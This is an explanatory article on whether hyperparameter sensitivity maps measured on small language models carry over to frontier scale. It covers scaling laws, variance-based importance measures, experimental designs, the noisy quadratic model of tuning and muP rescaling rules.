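# Whether small-scale sensitivity maps of training configurations transfer to frontier scale

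## What a sensitivity map says and what it would mean for it to transfer

A sensitivity map of training configurations describes how the result of training a neural network depends on choices its developers make beforehand, such as the learning rate, the network's size and its training data. Researchers make these maps by training hundreds of small networks under different settings and comparing the results. Frontier models, the most capable language models, cost far too much to train hundreds of times, so their developers rely on maps from smaller networks. Researchers have not settled how much of such a map still holds for a large model.

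When a developer grows a model and its training data at the same rate, the cost of a run rises with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run at 1 billion parameters costs as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, assumed that a developer can usually train the largest models only once. Time is also limited. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training time for frontier systems has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, toward a limit of about nine months, beyond which runs stop making economic sense.

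In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe the final run as the last step after experiments at various scales. But nobody repeats the final run hundreds of times to test other learning rates, so any statement about what a frontier model would have scored under other settings is an inference from smaller runs.

### A training run as a function

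A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, in many small steps, and the final loss is the loss at the end of training.

Developers fix the configuration before training starts. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. The batch size is the amount of text used to compute each step. Weight decay pulls the weights slightly toward zero at every step, and a schedule raises the learning rate at the start and lowers it toward the end. Numerical settings like these are called hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the parameters that training adjusts. The configuration also includes the architecture, the mixture of data and the optimizer, the algorithm that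 turns each batch into an update.

A training run can grow in width (the number of values each layer carries per token), depth (the number of layers), training tokens and batch size. Experiments seldom change only one of these. In the main series of models that Lourie and colleagues trained, width increases from 64 in the smallest model to 1,024 in the largest, depth increases from 2 layers to 16, and the number of training tokens grows in step with the number of parameters.

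A training run has a configuration x, a scale s and an outcome Y, usually final loss. Y varies slightly between runs with the same x and s because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) therefore studies the average outcome at one scale, g(x) = E[Y | x]. With scale included, this becomes g(x, s). A sensitivity map is an estimate of g over a region of configurations at small s, and a claim that the map transfers is a claim about g at a scale where hardly anyone has sampled it.

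To map sensitivity in their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues chose random values for seven settings in each run, including a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1, a batch size of 64 to 4,096 sequences and a weight decay between 0.0001 and 1. They trained 867 such configurations at 4 million parameters but only 64 at 268 million, so the map has the least data at the scale closest to frontier models.

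### The scaling law, and the settings it leaves out

One part of g has a well-known formula. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, a floor set by the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

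With those constants, a model with 70 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens should reach a loss of about 3.35, of which 1.66 is above the floor and therefore reducible. The same team tested its conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla should reach a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible.

The formula has no term for learning rate or weight decay. It gives the best loss attainable at a given N and D once someone has found good settings, which Lourie and colleagues call the fully tuned frontier. Their small models followed an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 configurations at each scale, but no visible law when they tried 4. Hoffmann and colleagues took most of the other settings from earlier work and rules of thumb, and did not search over them this way.

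The formula also omits batch size, so it assigns the same loss to two runs that process the same D tokens, even if one uses many small batches and the other a few large ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, therefore replace D with batch size and number of steps. The original form can also take more inputs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which still treats the 2022 fitting method as standard, applies that method to laws with any number k of inputs and 2k + 1 constants.

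Even this much-studied slice of the surface is less certain than the first report suggested. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for how model size should grow with compute between 0.454 and 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found an interval roughly fifty times wider and traced the narrow one to an optimizer that had stopped too early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from the original figure and found an interval about 0.045 wide, with a central estimate of 0.50. The practical advice to grow parameters and data together still holds.

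The law described the full set of original runs well, but prediction was a harder test. When Li and Maddison fitted it to only the runs that used less compute, it was less accurate at predicting runs with up to 50 times the compute of any in the fit.

To bring the settings back in, Lourie and colleagues multiply the reducible loss by a penalty for mistuning. Without a linear correction term that they also include, their model reads

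L(x; N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β) · [1 + (x − x\*)ᵀ H (x − x\*)]

Here x\* is the best configuration and H is a matrix of curvatures, which sets how steeply the loss rises as settings move away from x\*, one at a time or in pairs. The formula uses a product because any reasonable settings should bring the loss down to the floor in the limit of infinite size and data. In the simplest version, x\* and H are the same at every scale. Other versions let x\*, H, or both change with scale.

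### Five claims that can fail separately

A developer who applies a small map to a large model may be relying on any of five claims:

1. Certain settings matter much more than others, and certain settings need tuning together.
2. The best value of each setting lies in a particular place.
3. A given error in a setting costs a given amount of loss.
4. Training spikes or diverges once the settings pass a particular boundary.
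5. Of two discrete designs, such as normalizing a layer's signals before or after the layer does its work, one gives the lower loss.

Suppose the best learning rate halves every time the model doubles in width. The best value has not transferred, but a twofold error in the learning rate may still raise the loss by as much as it did before. Maximal update parameterization (muP) is a rule for rescaling settings with model size so that the best values stay the same. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) presents the general idea as a ratio, multiplying the small model's best setting by a prescribed factor to get the larger model's. A rule like this can give the correct x\* without determining how sharply the loss rises around it.

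Whether the harm from a mistake transfers also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a mistake adds 0.05 to the loss of the 70-million-parameter model above, which is 3% of its reducible loss. If the mistake also adds 0.05 to Chinchilla's loss, the absolute increase has transferred, but it now equals 20% of the reducible loss. If the mistake instead adds 3% of reducible loss at both scales, as the product formula with fixed H implies, Chinchilla's loss rises by about 0.007. Two people who agree on every measurement could therefore disagree about whether the harm transferred unless they specify the unit.

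Instability has to be measured separately. A quadratic is smooth everywhere, so a good fit near the optimum doesn't show where training breaks down. As the model grows, the best learning rate and the curvature around it could both stay fixed while the point where training breaks down moves closer to the optimum. A setting that worked well on the small model could then make training unstable on the large one.

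Each design has its own scaling law, and two laws can cross. For example, if one design has a reducible loss of 10/N^0.10 and another has 30/N^0.15, where N is the number of parameters, the first has the lower loss at 100 million parameters (1.58 versus 1.89) but the higher loss at 100 billion (0.79 versus 0.67). The curves cross at about 3.5 billion parameters, and perfect tuning of both designs at every size would not remove the crossing.

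### Shares of variance and local curvature

The usual measure of how much a setting matters is its share of variance. Let the settings vary independently over their tested ranges, and let V be the total variance of the loss. Fix setting i at one value, average the loss over all the other settings, and see how much that average changes as i moves through its range:

S_i = V_i / V, where V_i = Var(E[L | x_i])

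This is the first-order share of setting i. The interaction share of a pair is whatever the two explain jointly beyond what they explain alone:

S_ij = V_ij / V, where V_ij = Var(E[L | x_i, x_j]) − V_i − V_j

Larger groups follow the same pattern, and all the shares add up to one. These quantities are Sobol indices, which come from a decomposition called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) presents both. A setting's total index is the sum of every share that involves the setting, so it is never smaller than its first-order index, as *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) notes.

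Because nobody can train every combination that these averages cover, van Rijn and Hutter (2018), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, fit a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the runs they have and decompose the variance of its predictions.

Curvature is a different quantity, the second derivative of the loss at the optimum, and it depends only on the shape of the loss there. Lourie, He and Cho tested how far from the optimum this local description holds by training 1,024 configurations in each of three tasks, including a language-model task at 33 million parameters. A quadratic plus random noise accounted for the best third to half of the search space. They define the effective number of hyperparameters as the number of independent directions in which the loss rises, which is the rank of H, the matrix of second derivatives.

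Two settings can have equal curvature but explain very different shares of the variance in loss. Suppose the loss is (x − m)² + y², with x and y uniform on [−3, 3], so the best values are x = m and y = 0. The variance due to y is E[y⁴] − (E[y²])² = 16.2 − 9 = 7.2. The variance due to x is 7.2 + 4m² · 3, because moving the optimum off center adds a term −2mx, and x has a variance of 3. When m = 0, each setting explains half of the total variance. When m = 1.5, x explains 34.2 of the total 41.4, or about 83%.

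In both cases, the curvature along x is 2, and missing the best x by half a unit worsens the result by 0.25. Suppose m = 0 described a small model, m = 1.5 a large one, and x the logarithm of the learning rate. An analyst comparing shares would report that the learning rate had become almost five times as important as the other setting, although only the optimum's position within the tested range had changed. Shifting the range by the same amount, to [−1.5, 4.5], makes the shares equal again.

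The table adds two more surfaces over the original range.

| Loss | Share of x alone | Share of y alone | Interaction share | Curvature along x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 |
| (x − 1.5)² + y² | 83% | 17% | 0% | 2 |
| (x² + y²)/10 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.2 |
| (x − y)² | 14% | 14% | 71% | 2 |

Dividing the whole loss by ten also divides the increase in loss from any wrong setting by ten, but it leaves the variance shares unchanged. Stable shares are therefore no evidence that these increases are stable. In the last row, most of the variance comes from the interaction between x and y. The loss is lowest wherever x equals y, as might happen if the best learning rate rose in step with the batch size. Neither setting has a best value of its own, and the loss depends only on the difference between them, so the effective number of hyperparameters is one.

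Variance shares do not show what value a setting should take. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) criticizes functional ANOVA for not indicating whether to raise or lower a setting. Van Rijn and Hutter acknowledge that a setting can explain much of the variance on many datasets and still have the same best value on nearly all of them, in which case a good default would be enough and the setting would not need tuning.

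Bad configurations can also dominate the calculation. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), a few combinations of settings gave very high errors, and these outliers made each individual setting look unimportant. The remedy was to repeat the analysis on the best configurations only.

Measuring importance only near the optimum can reverse the ranking of settings. In *PED-ANOVA*, Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023) built a test function in which the weights on four settings change close to the optimum. The first setting matters most over the full range but least within one unit of the optimum.

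A comparison of importance across scales therefore needs a rule for choosing the region at each scale. One rule is to take the best tenth of configurations, which keeps the fraction of the search space fixed, but that tenth may include much worse losses on a small model than on a large one. Another is to take every configuration within a fixed distance of the best loss, but that region may cover a small fraction of the search space at one scale and a large fraction at another.

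## Measuring which settings matter, and whether the ranking holds as models grow

To make a sensitivity map, researchers choose a range for each setting and train networks with selected combinations of settings. They then fit a model that predicts the loss of the combinations they skipped, and use its predictions to calculate how much each setting matters. A different choice at any of these steps can change the ranking of the settings even when the networks behave the same way, so rankings from two model sizes are comparable only if the researchers made the same choices at both.

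### Ranges, scales and surrogates

In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues searched seven settings over these ranges:

| Setting | What it controls | Range | Sampling scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each step | 0.00001 to 0.1 | Log |
| Batch size | Amount of text per step | 64 to 4,096 sequences | Powers of two |
| Weight decay | Pull of the weights toward zero | 0.0001 to 1 | Log |
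| Warmup | Share of training over which the learning rate rises | 0.1% to 12.5% | Log |
| First averaging rate | How long the optimizer remembers past gradients | 0.7 to 0.999 | Logit |
| Second averaging rate | How long it remembers their squares | 0.9 to 0.9999 | Logit |
| RoPE base | How the model encodes the positions of tokens | 1,024 to 1,048,576 | Log |

A gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, which the optimizer computes from each batch.

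The researchers drew learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.1 on a log scale, which gives each factor of ten an equal share of the draws. About 25% of the draws therefore exceed 0.01, compared with about 90% on a linear scale. For the averaging rates, they used a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 1. Small differences matter there, since a rate of 0.999 averages over roughly 1,000 steps and a rate of 0.9999 over roughly 10,000. Half of the draws for the second averaging rate exceed 0.9967 on a logit scale, compared with about 3% on a linear one. As a rule of thumb, the study used a log scale for positive settings, a logit scale for settings bounded on both sides, and a linear scale for the rest.

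The sampling scale affects the ranking, as the range does. Switching from a linear to a log scale can change a setting's share of the variance without changing any configuration's loss.

Training takes most of the compute, but one run can supply several data points. Lourie and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each eighth of training, then trained a copy from each checkpoint while lowering its learning rate almost to zero. Each configuration thus gave losses for eight training lengths, though these losses are not independent because the runs share most of their training history.

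The fitted model, or surrogate, is often a random forest or a quadratic. Klein and Hutter, in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, needed no surrogate because they trained all 62,208 combinations in their grid four times each, using a two-layer network small enough for ordinary processors. Even with complete data, the ranking depended on how they measured importance. The initial learning rate had the highest importance over the whole grid. But when they started from the best configuration and changed one setting at a time, doubling the learning rate raised the test error by only 0.7%, while switching the first layer's activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input) raised it by 40%. The grid covered a 200-fold range of learning rates, so the whole-grid ranking reflects much larger changes than one doubling.

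### Choosing the combinations

If each of seven settings has a low and a high value, training every combination would take 2⁷ = 128 runs. A one-at-a-time sweep takes eight runs, one for the baseline and one for each setting changed on its own. The results are easy to interpret, but each effect comes from a single pair of runs and may hold only near that baseline.

Tuning one setting at a time can also be slow. Suppose the loss for two settings x and y is (x − y)² + 0.1(x + y)², which is roughly its shape when the best learning rate rises with the batch size. At x = y = 2, the loss is 1.6. Changing either setting alone lowers it only to about 1.45, while changing both to zero would eliminate it.

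A fractional factorial design also takes eight runs, but it changes several settings at once. The settings are labeled A to G, with + for high and − for low. The eight runs cover every combination of A, B and C, and the other four settings are products of these: D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC. So D is high whenever A and B are both high or both low. In the table, A is the learning rate, B is the batch size and D is the weight decay. The losses are invented.

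| Run | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC | F = BC | G = ABC | Small model's loss | Large model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 3.02 | 2.47 |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 2.98 | 2.53 |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 2.98 | 2.53 |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 3.02 | 2.47 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 3.02 | 2.47 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 2.98 | 2.53 |
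| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 2.98 | 2.53 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 3.02 | 2.47 |

Each setting is high in four runs and low in four. Its main effect, or average effect over the other settings, is the difference between the averages of these two groups. This difference has a quarter of the noise variance of one between two single runs, so the factorial design is much more precise than the sweep for the same compute.

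But in all eight runs, the column for weight decay equals the product of the columns for learning rate and batch size, so no calculation on these runs can separate the effect of weight decay from the interaction between the other two. Statisticians call such effects confounded. In this design, the main effect of each setting is confounded with three pairwise interactions. For weight decay, these are AB (learning rate and batch size), CG and EF.

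The invented losses show what can happen when an interaction changes with scale. At both sizes, high weight decay adds 0.02 to the loss and low weight decay subtracts 0.02, so switching from low to high raises the loss by 0.04. The small model has no interactions. In the large model, the loss falls by 0.05 when learning rate and batch size are both high or both low, and rises by 0.05 when they differ. An analyst who compares the averages would correctly conclude that high weight decay raises the small model's loss by 0.04, but wrongly conclude that it lowers the large model's by 0.06.

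The analyst could correct this error by adding eight runs with every sign reversed, but not by repeating the original eight. Reversing the signs works because weight decay is then low whenever learning rate and batch size match. The combined sixteen runs give the correct answer of 0.04 at both sizes. They still leave AB, CG and EF confounded with one another, so the analyst would know that some interaction had changed but not which.

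Real settings interact in ways that involve scale. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured how much the loss improves when the learning rate decays at the end of training. The improvement was generally larger with high learning rates and small batches, and it tended to grow with longer training. At the same settings, it was consistently larger for a model with 0.6 billion parameters than for one with 0.13 billion. A researcher who treated decay as one of the seven factors would therefore have to account for its interactions with at least two others and for a main effect that grows with model size.

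Random search draws a new value of every setting for each run, so 64 runs test 64 values of each setting, whereas a 64-run grid over three settings tests only four. Random search also replaces exact confounding with chance correlation. Among n random runs, the correlation between one setting and the product of two others is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.03 for 867 runs and 0.125 for 64. An interaction of 0.05 would distort an estimated main effect by about 0.002 with 867 runs and 0.006 with 64. Researchers can do the fewest runs at the largest model size, so apparent changes in a setting's importance are least trustworthy at that size.

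### The noisy quadratic model

The runs in a random search are independent draws from one distribution, so the distribution of losses carries information about the shape of the surface. Lourie, He and Cho built a model on this fact. Near the best configuration x\*, they write the loss as

Y = α + ½(x − x\*)ᵀ H (x − x\*) + ε, with ε normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ

Here α is the average loss of the best configuration, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, which is the rank of H, the matrix of second derivatives.

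They checked the noise term on ResNet18, an image classifier. They took eight configurations from a random search, ranging from very bad to the best, and retrained each 128 times with different random seeds. The error rates of all but the worst configuration closely followed a bell curve, and all but the two worst had about the same spread. Bad configurations are often unstable, so the statistical model describes only the part of the surface below some threshold loss.

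The next step is to work out how rare good configurations are. Ignore the noise for now. A configuration has a loss below y when

½(x − x\*)ᵀ H (x − x\*) ≤ y − α

which describes an ellipsoid in γ dimensions. The length of each axis is proportional to √(y − α), so the volume is proportional to (y − α) raised to the power γ/2. If the search samples each setting evenly on a suitable scale, the probability of landing in the ellipsoid is proportional to its volume. Let β be the loss at which the formula reaches a probability of one. (Here α and β are losses, unlike the exponents in the scaling law.) Then the probability that a random configuration has a loss of at most y is

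F(y) = ((y − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

Suppose a developer wants a configuration within 1% of the distance from α to β. If γ = 1, the probability of getting one is 0.01^(1/2), or one in ten. If γ = 4, it is 0.01², or one in 10,000.

The error of a search follows from the same formula. The chance that all M random runs have a loss above y is (1 − F(y))^M. Finding at least one run below y becomes likely once F(y) is around 1/M, and solving F(y) = 1/M for the distance to the optimum gives

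y − α = (β − α) · M^(−2/γ)

For large M, the expected distance is this value times a constant, which is 2 when γ = 1 and about 0.89 when γ = 4. Lourie and colleagues (2026) derive the exact expectation, which the table gives as a percentage of β − α.

| Number of runs | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 20% | 41% |
| 16 | 0.65% | 5.9% | 22% |
| 64 | 0.05% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 256 | 0.003% | 0.4% | 5.5% |

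For large M, quadrupling the number of runs divides the error by sixteen when γ = 1 but only halves it when γ = 4. By one calculation, a search that needs 100 runs when γ = 2 needs about 14 when γ = 1 and 858 when γ = 3, other things equal.

These figures assume no noise. With noise, the lowest loss among many runs can fall below α by luck, and luck tends to lower it further as the number of runs grows. Reporting the lowest loss from a large search may therefore overstate how good the configuration is.

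The error formula can also guide how to divide a compute budget between model sizes. Lourie and colleagues treat a scaling law as a straight line on log axes and calculate how far an error at one size shifts the prediction at a larger one. With four evenly spaced sizes and a target one step beyond the largest, an error at the largest size shifts the prediction by its full amount, errors at the smallest and third sizes shift it by half their amount, and an error at the second size has no effect. If a run at each size takes four times as much compute as a run at the size below, and γ is one at the two largest sizes, the best plan gives the largest size about 20% fewer runs than the third but three times as much compute. They have not yet run an experiment designed this way.

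### The search from 4 million to 268 million parameters

Lourie, He and Cho concluded in 2025 that the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, depended more on the choice of settings than on the model. Searching seven settings, they estimated γ = 2 for all three of AlexNet, ResNet18 and ConvNeXt Tiny, which are image classifiers with very different designs. Searching five settings, they estimated γ = 1 for both versions they tested of the text model DeBERTa.

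The 2026 study tested whether γ also stays the same as the model grows. Lourie and colleagues trained language models at seven sizes, each about twice the last, on 32 tokens of educational web text per parameter. The main series has 867 configurations at 4 million parameters, 826 to 934 at each of the next three sizes, 128 each at 67 million and 134 million, and 64 at 268 million. The search ranges were the same at every size. They also drew the number of layers and attention heads at random in a parallel series, which has about 128 configurations per size and goes up to 134 million parameters.

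They fitted scaling laws to models of up to 34 million parameters and compared the predictions with the losses of larger models. The results improved gradually with the number of configurations per size. With 4 configurations they found no law, with 16 they could not estimate one reliably, with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated weakly, and with 256 it was accurate. The noisy quadratic model could explain this. At 4 million parameters, they fitted the quadratic to roughly the best 8% of runs, and there is a 72% chance that four random runs all miss that region.

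Two other refinements made the law's predictions more accurate, but a recognizable law appeared without either. Letting the learning rate decay cut the prediction's test error by 98%, and choosing the best configuration separately for each training length cut it by half. The method of counting parameters made little difference.

Estimates of γ fell as the number of parameters rose, and reached one in the larger models. Training on more tokens had much less effect. Good configurations also filled a growing share of the search space. If γ does fall this way, a developer needs far fewer runs to tune a large model than a small one, and can do the part of the search that needs many runs on small models, where each run takes less compute.

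The fitting method and small samples limit what can be concluded from the fall in γ. The fit restricted γ to values between one and the number of settings searched, so an estimate of one at the largest sizes may mean that one direction still matters, or only that the fit had reached its lower limit. For final losses at 268 million parameters, the fit used only the best 32 of 64 runs. Even if α were known exactly, an exponent estimated from 32 losses would have a standard error of about 18%.

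The fitted region also changed, from the best 8% of runs at 4 million parameters to the best 50% at 134 million and 268 million. This widening could explain some of the fall in γ, because γ can depend on how close to the optimum the fitted runs are. Suppose the loss is x² + 0.01y², with x and y between −1 and 1, so that y never adds more than 0.01. Fitting losses up to 0.1 above the optimum captures mostly the effect of x and gives a γ close to one, but fitting only losses within 0.001 gives a γ of two. In the study, about 8% of configurations at 4 million parameters were within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with about 28% at 134 million. The best half at 134 million therefore extends further from the optimum, measured in loss, than the best 8% at 4 million.

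Every run used the same random seeds, so the order of the data and other random details stayed constant. This makes comparisons between settings cleaner, but the study cannot show how much a different order would have changed the losses. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. When a model of 77 million parameters continued training from the same checkpoint with batches in a different order, the loss on held-out text differed by nearly 0.5 nats, the natural-log unit of loss. That measurement came partway through training, and the difference might well be smaller at the end. Tiny disturbances to the weights or to the optimizer's memory changed the loss by less than 0.06 nats, but one of them changed the model's top prediction for 36% of tokens after 200 steps, which a map of loss alone would miss.

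Lourie and colleagues also warn that scale might affect γ differently under another parameterization, such as muP. A rule that only multiplied the overall learning rate by a constant at each model size would shift the optimum on a log scale and leave H unchanged. But muP also changes the starting weights and the relative learning rates of different layers, so the training itself would differ.

Finally, γ counts the directions that matter without identifying which settings they involve. If γ = 1 at two model sizes, the one direction could be the learning rate alone at the smaller size and a combination of learning rate and batch size at the larger. γ can fall whether the ranking of the settings stays the same or changes completely.

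### Importance across training budgets

Older work on automated tuning measured importance scores directly, at several training lengths. In *Auto-Pytorch*, Zimmer, Lindauer and Hutter (2020) trained 2,000 random configurations on each of 35 datasets for 12, 25 and 50 passes through the data, with three seeds each. The configurations in the resulting collection, LCBench, varied seven settings: the number of layers, the maximum width, the batch size, the learning rate, the strength of weight decay, the momentum and the dropout rate (the fraction of units randomly switched off during training).

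Functional ANOVA ranked the number of layers as the most important setting, above the learning rate, but a local method that varied each setting around one good configuration ranked the learning rate first. Both sets of scores were quite stable across the three budgets. In the ANOVA scores, the learning rate became slightly more important with longer training, while weight decay and batch size became slightly less important.

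This is good evidence that a short run can show which settings matter in a longer run of the same network. It covers a fourfold range of training length, on tabular data, with networks of at most five layers and 512 units per layer. Depth and width were among the settings searched, so the study could not test whether the other settings matter equally in small and large networks. The study also held dataset quality and the schedule's shape fixed.

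Stable importance scores also did not guarantee a stable ranking of configurations. On LCBench both were stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between results after 12 and 50 passes. Zimmer and colleagues then repeated the analysis in a larger search space, with two optimizers, two types of network and several more training techniques. The importance scores were again stable across budgets, but on some datasets the rank correlations were quite low. In Klein and Hutter's complete grid, short runs predicted the ranking of all configurations after 100 passes better than they predicted the ranking of the best ones, whose final errors were close together. The ranking of the best configurations is what mainly matters to a developer who uses short runs to choose one.

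### Importance and interactions across model sizes

For language models of different sizes, the evidence on rankings is thinner and mostly indirect. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski et al., 2026) applied functional ANOVA to small networks trained on a synthetic regression task. The learning rate dominated, followed by the share of training spent lowering it, and weight decay had almost no importance. But the paper pooled networks of different widths before calculating the scores, so they give an average ranking and cannot show whether the ranking changed with width.

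The best learning rate and batch size appear to depend only weakly on a model's shape. *Predictable Scale* (2025) varied the width, the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the size of the feed-forward layers, while holding the model's overall scale fixed and training every model on 8 billion tokens. The best learning rate generally stayed between about 0.0007 and 0.002, a factor of about three, and the best batch size was around 131,000 or 262,000 tokens. A map made with one shape should therefore be roughly usable for another of the same size. However, the experiment held model size and the amount of data fixed, and these change most on the way to a frontier model.

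Other settings interact strongly with model size. One is the number of times developers repeat the training data when they run short of text. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared repetition counts on text from Wikipedia. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower average loss than 24. At 80 million, 24 gave the lower loss by 0.139 nats, a much larger difference than the 0.008 nats between 24 and 16 repetitions at the same size.

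The paper also explains why measuring the small model more precisely would not have prevented the mistake. The ranking reverses when the option with the higher loss on the small model improves more than the other as the model grows, by more than the initial gap between them. More runs at 35 million parameters would give a more precise estimate of that gap, but would not help measure how much each option improves with size. That requires a second model size, and even then the developer has to assume that the trend continues.

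The largest models in these comparisons appear in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a finished language model on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. It tested the same nine configurations at every size, combining three learning rates with three values of a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. It fixed the other training settings within each sweep and scored the results on four chat benchmarks, where another language model judges the answers.

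The rankings of the nine configurations agreed between the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and among the models from 4 to 14 billion, but they reversed between these two groups. Noisy scoring could account for part of the reversal at 0.6 billion parameters, where two judge models disagreed about the ranking (a correlation of −0.27). It is a poor explanation at 1.7 billion, where the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

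This result does not contradict the falling γ that Lourie and colleagues found, since DPO starts from a trained model and the scores are judgments of quality instead of pretraining loss. It also does not show that the learning rate became more or less important. The three shared learning rates cover only a fourfold range, from 0.000001 to 0.000004, and Mahadik and colleagues estimate that the best learning rate fell steadily as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In their wider search at 4 billion parameters, the best chat scores came at 0.0000004, below all three shared values. If the best learning rate moves from one side of the shared range to the other, the ranking within that range reverses, even if the curvature around the optimum stays the same.

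## Rescaling rules meant to keep the best settings fixed

When the best learning rate changes as models grow, a developer can measure the change on several small models and extrapolate. The developer can also derive from the network's structure how each setting should change with size, and build those changes into the training code. The best-known rule of this kind is muP, which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021.

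Researchers have tested muP on transformers, the usual architecture for language models, at sizes up to 10 billion parameters, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026). *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open models trained with variants of muP and notes that the configuration files of Grok-2, a commercial model, suggest that its developers used muP too.

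### How far one step moves a layer

A unit in a hidden layer of width n computes a weighted sum of n inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If the inputs have size about 1 and the starting weights are random with variance 1/n, each term has size about 1/√n and a random sign. The terms mostly cancel, so the sum is about √n · 1/√n = 1 at any width.

Training moves the weights less randomly. Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step. The gradient for weight wⱼ is proportional to its input xⱼ. For a single example, the weights with positive inputs therefore all move one way and those with negative inputs move the other way. The n resulting changes to the unit's output add up instead of canceling, so the output moves by about n · η. To keep that movement the same at every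 width, η has to shrink as 1/n.

At width 256, a learning rate of 0.004 moves the output by about 256 × 0.004 = 1.0. At width 4,096, the same rate would move it by about 16.4, which is far larger than a signal of size 1. Dividing the rate by 16, to 0.00025, brings the movement back to 1.0.

An embedding layer instead stores one vector of n numbers for each token in the vocabulary and looks up the vector it needs. It doesn't sum over n, so each number in the output moves by η at any width, and the learning rate can stay constant. The learning rate can also stay constant for the gains in layer normalization, which multiply each value separately.

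Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, derive the whole rule this way and compare it with a standard parameterization:

| Part of the model | Standard learning rate | muP learning rate | muP rate at width 4,096, if 0.004 at width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1/n | Constant | 0.004 |
| Hidden weights | 1/n | 1/n | 0.00025 |
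| Output weights | 1/n | 1/n | 0.00025 |
| Layer normalization gains | 1/n | Constant | 0.004 |

muP also differs from the standard rule in its initial output weights and its attention scaling. It starts the output weights with variance 1/n² instead of 1/n. Training changes the vector that enters the output layer, and those changes may align with the output weights. Under the standard rule, n aligned terms of size 1/√n would then add up to √n, while muP's terms of size 1/n keep the total near 1. Attention compares tokens by taking the dot product of two vectors with d entries each. This product grows as √d when the vectors are unrelated and as d when they are aligned. The standard rule divides it by √d, and muP divides it by d.

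"Standard parameterization" means different things in different papers. Kalra and Barkeshli's version scales every learning rate by 1/n, where n is the width, while the usual software defaults keep the rate the same at every width. Their comparison therefore tests only what muP adds to the 1/n rule, not the effect of the rule itself.

### What the derivation assumes

The argument applies to a few training steps at very large width, on a fixed dataset, with updates that align fully with the inputs. Real training meets none of these conditions. Kalra and Barkeshli trained networks between 128 and 2,048 units wide for 10,000 steps, so the steps far outnumbered the units. The dataset also usually grows with the model. Widening a model 16-fold at fixed depth gives it about 256 times as many parameters. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters and the batch size stays the same, the model also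 trains for about 256 times as many steps.

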